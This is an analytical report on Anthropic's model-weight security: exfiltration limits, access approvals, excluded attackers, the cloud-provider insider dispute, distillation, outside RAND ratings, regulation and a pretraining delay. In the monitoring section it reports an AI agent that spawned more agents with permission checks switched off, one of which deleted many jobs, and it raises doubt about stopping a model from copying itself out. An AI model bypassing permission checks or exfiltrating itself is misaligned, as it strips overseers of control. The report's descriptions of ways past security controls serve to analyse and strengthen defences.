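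Two controls hinder that final step, exfiltration. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. It also uses its cloud providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. Without this second control, an attacker inside Anthropic's cloud account might copy the weights to another account with the same provider, which might bypass the speed limit.

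A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. This hinders both a dishonest employee acting alone and an outsider who has taken over one person's account. Under Anthropic's non-binding October 2024 plan for such approvals, nobody would have permanent, high-level access. Staff who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval before receiving temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The weakness is that the colleague may approve routine requests without reading them carefully or may be involved in the theft.

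Anthropic also limits employees' computers to programs the company has approved in advance, so malware shouldn't start even if someone downloads it. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, so a stolen password won't work on the thief's own laptop. These rules do less against an attacker who tampers with a program already on the approved list. To guard against such tampering, the 2024 plan relied on scanning outside software for known problems and checking where each package came from.

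Three more controls deal with stolen logins. Staff log in with a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Malware can get around the physical key by stealing a session from someone who has already logged in, but the thief then has at most an hour and must work from inside Anthropic's network, where the rules on approved software apply.

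Anthropic separates networks of different sensitivity to stop an attacker who breaks into a weakly protected system from moving on to a better protected one. This control is the most relevant to the argument about the blog in March because, if it works, an attacker who took over a badly protected publishing system could not easily get from there to the weights.

The last control is monitoring, in which Anthropic collects its security logs in one place and uses software to look for unusual patterns. Most of the other controls are much less useful without this, because slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices the theft in time. The 2024 plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any access to one is a strong warning. The 2026 list doesn't mention decoys, perhaps because Anthropic preferred not to advertise them.

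An incident in the August report suggests that Anthropic can't see everything that happens on its own machines. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

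The missing records concerned AI activity, which Anthropic monitors separately, so the incident doesn't show that the security logs around the weights have similar gaps. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But an agent working on a sensitive cluster is in some ways an insider. After reading the August report, thezvi was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

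Anthropic described its programme cautiously, saying that it "attempts" to layer its defences and has "attempted to broadly align" them with outside standards such as ISO 27001, which is widely used for managing information security. Anthropic also doesn't say in its list how completely it applies each control. This matters because a rule that only approved devices can connect protects far less if a few old servers are exempt.

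### How much the size of the weights helps

An invented example shows why Anthropic limits outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy them is:

time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A thief could copy the weights in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which would give the security team more time to notice.

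| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A draft document of 100 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a tenth of a second |

The middle row is included because a thief could make the file much smaller by storing each number less precisely, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Sending the data through four machines at once saves just as much time. If an attacker controls several machines, limiting each one is therefore not enough, and Anthropic has to limit or at least monitor the total sent across all of them.

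A low limit needn't interfere with the business. The machines that answer customers have to hold a copy of the weights, but they mostly send out text, and 10 megabits per second is enough for more than a million characters. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it wrote that rate limits can turn the size of the weights into "a security advantage", in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. It also expected to improve on the limits it had then.

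Nothing else that Anthropic lost in 2026 was large enough for a bandwidth limit to protect. The Mythos draft could have been sent out in a fraction of a second at either speed, and an API key is a single line of text. Any limit that lets staff send email would let both through.

### The attackers ASL-3 is not meant to stop

ASL-3 is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic put three kinds of attacker explicitly out of scope:

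- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new combination of attack methods or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks around zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. This includes people who have never worked with the weights. Requiring a second employee's approval should still hinder them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough to stop them.

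Until May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and also reported on putting the ASL-3 standard into practice. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model and use it to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

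This reasoning has a gap, because a single thief who puts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. It is also weaker now, because Anthropic wrote it before Mythos, whose most worrying ability is hacking. According to ai.rud.is, offensive hacking is still not one of the four dangers the policy formally covers. Intelligence services are among those with the most to gain from a model that finds zero-days, and ASL-3 does not cover operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

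ASL-3's exclusion of insiders also makes it weaker in one respect than RAND's level SL3, which is meant to stop an employee with sensitive access. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says labs will probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at that threshold. It also promises that, once AI can automate AI research, it will pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it had launched the first of these by April.

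Anthropic explains the difference as a collective action problem. If one careful lab stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy was stricter. Its central commitment, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company now sets public goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. This is more honest than a promise it might not have kept, but it also means Anthropic has given no date for reaching SL4, which it thinks is necessary.

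In February, Anthropic wrote that stopping the excluded attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had added by August that no other frontier developer could stop them either. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, but the outside ratings published in December give little reason to doubt this claim, at least for OpenAI.

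### Why Anthropic expects protection to get harder

In the August report's appendix on weight security, Anthropic gave three reasons why the task is becoming more difficult, which ai.rud.is summarises.

Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have less mature security than others. Every new site that runs Claude needs a copy of the weights, so a thief can target the site with the weakest security.

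AI models are also improving faster than defences. Attackers who want the weights can use these models to become too sophisticated for Anthropic to reliably stop. Better models help defenders as well, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to Apple and Microsoft first. But defenders have to find the flaws and repair every affected system, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired system.

The third reason is that Anthropic's other safeguards make theft more attractive. The company is checking customers' identities more strictly, making distillation harder and limiting customers' option to have none of their data retained. Each measure makes it harder to get unrestricted use of Claude through an account, so someone determined to get it may decide to steal the weights instead.

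Anthropic's unreleased models probably strengthen this incentive. thezvi notes that the August report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic will use only internally. Outsiders can't buy access to it or distil it through an ordinary account, so a rival would have to get it from inside the company.

Six of the ten controls in the August list have caveats, all of which Anthropic redacted without indicating which controls they concern. The February list had only one redaction, in a footnote to the rule about a second employee's approval. The increase might mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses or had examined the same controls more thoroughly. A caveat presumably describes something a control fails to do, so a reader who takes the ten controls at face value is probably overestimating them.

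Anthropic has good reason to hide the caveats, since a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. The usual solution is to show them to someone independent. Anthropic's policy allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an external review in which the reviewers see almost everything. thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the completely unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Before that, it had to show it to all staff with regular clearance. The change is sensible security for a growing company, but it leaves fewer people who could object if the public version were misleading.

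### The dispute over cloud providers

The most detailed public challenge to these claims came in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there. He argued that a lab's weights are at most as safe as the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic had promised more security than those data centres could provide.

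Anthropic's policy at the time listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would protect against. Claude runs in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, for instance by altering the access logs. A competent team could then read the weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on the measures needed to prevent this, and Habryka inferred that most data centres had not yet adopted them.

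He objected that Anthropic's written policy did not match what it was doing. He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at AI labs was good for the world, because a company that expects rivals to steal its model may hesitate to spend $100 billion training it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton replied in a short email that the May 2025 change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

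Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also replied that the scenario was out of scope. His argument holds only if people at a cloud provider count as Anthropic's insiders. Karnofsky considered this a natural reading and cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cyber-defence agency. Habryka reported that he had asked 5 to 15 people, who all took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He estimated that the wider reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100.

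Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". Most data-centre staff have no authorised access to the weights, so on his reading they are ordinary attackers whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop. His impression was that it does, though he said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

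By then the disagreement was mostly about hardware. A commenter on Habryka's post described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent any Amazon employee, whatever their privileges, from accessing customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. The review is good evidence that Nitro would stop a rogue technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership, because Amazon designs the system and could presumably alter a machine before Claude ran on it.

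Such an order seems unlikely. Habryka himself gave about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He imagined a company whose share price depends 30 per cent on having the best model, and a theft that makes having it 10 per cent more likely. If that means 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft pays if discovery would cost the company less than 30 per cent of its value. Max Hodak objected on Twitter that the executives would be risking prison and wouldn't calculate this way. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions for what he thought was a smaller prize.

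Habryka had the better reading of the policy. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and did not exempt the companies best placed to spy. Few readers would guess that "insider" covers an executive at a competitor. Anthropic's staff were probably right that the scenario added little to the danger that worried them in 2025, small groups of terrorists. Whether Anthropic was breaking its own rules depends on hardware protections that outsiders haven't seen.

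Another commenter argued that if the standard exempts a large share of Anthropic's technical staff as sophisticated insiders, it is hard to see how the company can be highly protected against organised criminals, who commonly hack an employee and then use that person's access. The controls on stolen logins partly address this, because they are meant to make an employee's account much less useful to an outsider than to the employee.

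Karnofsky said he would push to clarify this in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, but in that month's Risk Report it defined sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as before and still didn't say whether the term includes a partner's staff. It also still listed corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 covers. In August it acknowledged that its providers' security is uneven, which supports at least part of Habryka's argument. He had suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

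### Losing abilities without losing the weights

Distillation gives a competitor some of what the weights contain without a break-in. If each of the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's measure of a successful attack is 100 kilobytes, they total 1 gigabyte, or one two-thousandth the size of the weights in the earlier example. Sending them at 10 megabits per second would take about 13 minutes. They would leave as ordinary answers to a paying customer, and Anthropic can't block that kind of traffic without closing its business.

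Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs could pass the results on to their governments' military and intelligence services. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since distillation also produces cheaper competitors, but the point about safeguards is sound because developers have to take steps to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

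Even a partial copy could be useful for cyberattacks. In its September threat report, Anthropic argued that commentators pay too much attention to AI's ability to write exploits. It saw a greater risk in AI helping attackers at every stage of an operation, letting them work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. A distilled model could do much of this even if it couldn't match Mythos at finding zero-days.

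Anthropic's main defence is to reveal less of the model's reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's thinking instead of the full text since Claude Opus 4. Fable 5 also writes short explanations between steps when it uses tools. Anthropic has the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase and shorten those of 50 to 500 tokens before the customer sees them.

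Anthropic tested these defences by training basic models on transcripts from real use, as a thief would, and measuring how much the models improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. A fault weakened the paraphrasing on one of Anthropic's services for a few days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

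## Outside ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic against state hackers

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. At that level, a lab should be able to keep out criminals but probably not the intelligence services of a country like China. Anthropic objected to the reviewers' methods, although it had admitted in August that it could not reliably stop such services.

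### Where the ratings come from

The Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter for the rating. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story, says Reuters could not verify the report and neither company immediately replied to its questions. The reviews do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in them.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, gave a similar judgement under her own name. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta quotes her saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". This is slightly harsher than the judgement of the unnamed sources, who allowed that the companies might have reached level 3. The summary above Mehta's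 article is harsher still, placing both below the "required" level 3, but no law requires that level.

"Just below" presumably means that a lab has all but a few of the measures for level 3. The published accounts don't list the missing measures or show whether one company is ahead. Both companies are far from level 4, the first level meant to stop state services.

Other people who follow the labs have reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, rates frontier companies' security at roughly level 3. In an earlier talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team put the labs at level 2 or 3. This agreement supports the rating somewhat, but the field is small and these people may have relied on each other's judgements.

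A rating can also go out of date even if a lab's defences don't change. AI has made attacks cheaper since RAND defined its levels in 2024, so a crime syndicate with good AI tools may now be able to mount attacks that only a state could afford then. A lab would then have to add protections just to stay at level 3.

### Anthropic's objection

Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the Financial Times's description of the reviews, saying that RAND did them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is the most specific public information about how the reviewers worked. They might have relied on published policies, interviews or what they could see of the companies' systems from the internet, but nobody has said which.

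The objection is reasonable, because many of the measures that distinguish level 3 from level 2 are hard to see from outside, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how well the company watches for dishonest insiders. A reviewer without internal access can't test whether Anthropic's rule requiring a second employee's approval has exceptions, or whether colleagues approve requests without checking them.

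A lack of access is a good reason to be less certain about the rating, but it could have made the rating too high as easily as too low. An outsider may miss both undisclosed defences and holes in the advertised ones. Anthropic redacted caveats from its August list of controls, so a reviewer who relied on the public version would probably have been too generous.

Anthropic's admission in August leaves little to dispute about state attackers. The remaining question is whether the company fully meets level 3. Its own documents partly support Rosen on this too, because ASL-3 doesn't promise protection against the sophisticated insiders whom level 3 is meant to stop, though the company may be better protected than it promises.

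Anthropic would also find it awkward to reject the scale, because Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, is among the experts thanked for contributing to RAND's 2024 report. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom the Financial Times quoted criticising the labs, is also thanked. Neither necessarily agreed with everything in the report.

Less evidence is available on OpenAI, which has published no reply to the ratings for Reuters or the other accounts to quote. CBS News' recent *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report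 flaws.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting such attempts, since it can fix the flaws that friendly researchers report so that spies can't use them. Still, the three people at a small firm who broke in had far fewer resources than the attackers a level 3 lab should withstand. How much the break-in counts against OpenAI's rating depends on how close it brought them to the weights, because RAND's scale measures only the security of the weights.

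Better access for reviewers would settle much of this. Anthropic has already let staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It could give a security reviewer similar access to the systems that hold the weights, and let that person publish a rating that leaves out the technical details. Every outsider with access is another person whom an intelligence service could bribe or impersonate, but a few carefully vetted reviewers seem to add little to the risk from Anthropic's own staff and cloud providers.

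### What thieves are known to have taken

No theft of a frontier model's weights from a lab seems to be publicly known as of early December 2026. The best-documented thefts from AI companies involved know-how.

The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers to a personal account. Prosecutors said in a 2024 indictment that he took more than 500 files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

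Google discovered Ding's main uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. It searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. His method worked well for documents but would have been useless for copying terabytes of weights. He was also the kind of employee RAND had in mind at level 3, because he had legitimate access and didn't need to hack anything.

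In the other well-known case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

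After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and said his security concerns were not the reason. It also disagreed with his description of its security.

Both cases stayed out of public view for more than a year, one because the company hadn't noticed and the other because the company chose not to disclose it. The absence of a publicly known weight theft is therefore only modest evidence that none has happened. A state service that had stolen a model could use it for hacking and research without telling anyone. If a foreign company sold access to a stolen model, customers might recognise the original's behaviour, but that wouldn't prove theft, because a distilled model can behave similarly.

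Distillation is much better documented. In September Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's abilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes only one case involving the company's strongest models, Fable or the Mythos class, and that case was illicit distillation, not hacking.

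In October Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, warned that Chinese theft of advanced AI models could undermine America's technological lead. "Theft" here could mean stealing weights, distillation or both, and the remedies are very different. Isolating the servers that store the weights does not stop a customer from distilling a model by asking it thousands of questions.

The attackers seem capable. On the day of the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets them move quickly between organisations. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has historically denied such accusations. If the report is right, such attackers have breached organisations with far more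 experience of foreign espionage than any AI lab.

Labs also hold a newer kind of secret that RAND's scale for weight security doesn't cover. That same week, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Mehta describes the discoveries as software that can break certain encryption standards, which may be more than the NSA's statement supports. A mathematical method might fit on a few pages, so a lab with excellent protection for its weights could still lose one the way Google lost Ding's files.

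### What stronger security would cost

According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict which employees can reach sensitive information. All of these measures would probably slow research.

Isolation is the most disruptive because researchers constantly download software and use online services, and they increasingly rely on AI agents that do both for them. On an isolated network, someone has to inspect each piece of software before it comes in and each result before it goes out. A lab can't fully isolate the machines that answer customers, because questions and answers have to pass through. It can isolate the stored copies and the models it uses only for research, but then it has to maintain two ways of working.

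Supply-chain controls mean checking the chips, network equipment and software that a lab buys before trusting them with the weights. This takes time, and some suppliers would fail. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated inside the Trump White House, which concluded that the data centres then being built in the US for advanced AI were all vulnerable to Chinese espionage. If that is even roughly right, a lab that insisted on secure buildings would have to wait for new ones or pay for expensive changes. Anthropic has instead been adding computing power from providers whose security it considers less mature.

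Restricting staff access can slow safety research as well as the development of better models. To understand why a model behaves badly, researchers often need to examine its internal activity, which means working with the weights or with software that reads them. A lab can build tools that show researchers what they need without letting them copy anything, but writing and maintaining those tools takes work.

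Companies often argue against such delays because China would catch up. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, told The Washington Times (2024) that this argument was "an illusion". He has a point, since a lead is worth little if a rival country can copy the result.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely theft is. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, and that a theft of weights would wipe it out entirely. If better security lowers the chance of theft but costs some delay, the expected lead stays the same when:

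delay = lead × (chance of theft now − chance with better security) ÷ (1 − chance with better security)

| Chance of theft now | Chance with better security | Longest delay that preserves the expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About two weeks |
| 30% | 10% | Two months |
| 50% | 10% | Four months |

The percentages are invented, and the formula leaves out two important things. A thief needs enough chips to make use of a stolen model, which is a reason to accept less delay. A stolen model without safeguards could also do great harm whoever is ahead, which is a reason to accept more. The table still shows why people who agree about China can disagree about security. Those who think theft is unlikely will see a two-month delay as helping China, while those who think it quite likely will see the delay as protecting the lead.

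The calculation is less favourable for a single company. Amodei wrote that the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that slows down for two months loses much of its advantage over domestic competitors, while most of the benefit of preventing a theft goes to the country and to potential victims of the stolen model. So even a lab that took the threat seriously would probably spend less on security than is good for everyone else.

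### Rules and help from the government

This is the best argument for Neuberger's position. She led intelligence operations at the NSA before she worked at the White House, and she sees a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. They "should frankly be required to do a lot more", she told the Financial Times. The size of the mismatch is hard to judge because the accounts of her remarks give no figures for either company's security budget. But a rule that applied to every American lab would remove much of the competitive reason for spending too little.

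A badly written rule could also do harm. Anthropic once published lists of required controls for future models, then dropped them because it found them too rigid. A legal list would be harder to change, and companies might focus on passing inspections instead of stopping attackers. Requiring a result would probably be better. For example, the law could require a skilled team to try to copy the weights every year and report to the government how far it got. Such a test would be expensive, and the government would need people able to judge it.

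American rules also wouldn't bind foreign developers, several of which publish the weights of strong models. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Claude, there is little point in stealing Claude's weights to get those abilities. If Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind American ones, as Amodei estimates, a model's weights might need the strictest protection for only about a year, though by then the lab would have a newer model to protect.

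Rosen wants the government to help the labs as well as make demands of them. She argued that they would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialised expertise. A lab can see attacks on its own network, but an intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service is targeting, how it recruits employees and which flaws it is using. Security teams could use that information to decide what to look for. The former Anthropic employee who put labs at level 2 or 3 also thought the strongest protection would require companies and the government to cooperate.

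Both the government and the labs face obstacles to sharing secrets. Lab employees would need security clearances, and many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens. Agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them. Anthropic had also spent part of the year fighting the Pentagon in court over whether the company was a security risk, which probably made sharing harder. And if the reports about the CIA and FBI are right, the government doesn't know how to reliably keep these attackers out of its own networks. The labs would probably benefit more from its knowledge of who is attacking than from copying its defenses.

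### What the law asks of a lab

The law in California and the EU already covers weight security, but it leaves the companies to decide most of what that means.

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably refers to unpublished weights, since the weights of a model like Claude stay secret after launch.

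SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for security, so a lab could comply by honestly describing level 2 protections and keeping to them. If it broke its own framework or made false statements about following it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls SB 53 "relatively light touch transparency legislation" and notes that it came almost three years after ChatGPT.

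The law requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it until someone got hurt. This is another reason the lack of a publicly known theft doesn't show that none has happened.

The EU's AI Act sets a more demanding standard on paper. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission can fine providers that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that explains how providers can show they comply.

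Under the code, each company names the attackers its security is meant to stop. The list has to include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the company expects given how capable its models are. The company then has to choose security measures suited to those attackers. The code's suggestions include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights and having independent experts test the defences. Companies should also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. These reports go to the authorities, so the public might still not hear of a theft.

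The minimum in the code is close to RAND's level 3. But a company that expects attacks by states is supposed to take them into account, and Anthropic plainly expects them. The Commission could therefore ask whether protection that Anthropic considers insufficient against such attackers is "adequate". Anthropic could answer that no developer does better. That defence would be stronger if "adequate" means good practice for the industry than if it means enough to stop the likely attackers.

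US trade-secret law also gives labs some incentive not to be careless, because a company can use it against a thief like Ding only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Anthropic became a listed company in November, so it is also subject to a disclosure rule that the US securities regulator adopted in 2023. The rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A theft of Claude's weights would surely qualify as important, but the exception might well apply.

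Anthropic has asked for stricter federal rules. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government. Amodei's essay of 30 November went further. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he suggested blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This proposal, if adopted, would finally tie how well a developer must protect a model to how dangerous the model is.

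### Six weeks' delay for the next model

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic was already applying a similar rule to itself. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Reports differed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson described a pause in the release of the latest model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of the essay, which is clearly about pretraining. The confusion may have arisen because Amodei, in passages Johnson quotes, also mentioned two other delays. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic delays next frontier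 Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the six-week delay affected a future generation, not the models already on sale.

If a lab postpones pretraining until its defences are better, spies have no new weights to steal in the meantime. If it only postpones the release of a finished model, they can still steal that model's weights.

Amodei wrote that the delay was primarily meant to give Anthropic time to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights. He also wrote that it was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred, so the announcement is not evidence that someone had stolen, or nearly stolen, Claude. But Anthropic would probably not have postponed its most important project to improve its weight security if it had been satisfied with that security, so the delay fits well with the rating that the Financial Times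 reported four days later.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know the original schedule or how Anthropic used its chips in the meantime. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had described it so publicly. Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work that included alignment. That would be an odd thing to do just for show, because it takes skilled people away from the next model for longer than six weeks.

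Six weeks is a lot to give up in a race this close, between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei described, but it is little time to improve physical security. In a few weeks, a lab can remove unnecessary access, tighten its limits on outgoing data and close known gaps, but it can't construct new buildings or design new hardware, which is the sort of work that protection against states would require. Anthropic might get from just below level 3 to level 3 by January, but it is very unlikely to reach level 4.

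Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will judge its own progress while more than 100 people are reassigned and competitors are presumably still training. An outside reviewer with access to the weight-security systems could tell Anthropic and everyone else whether the six weeks had been enough.
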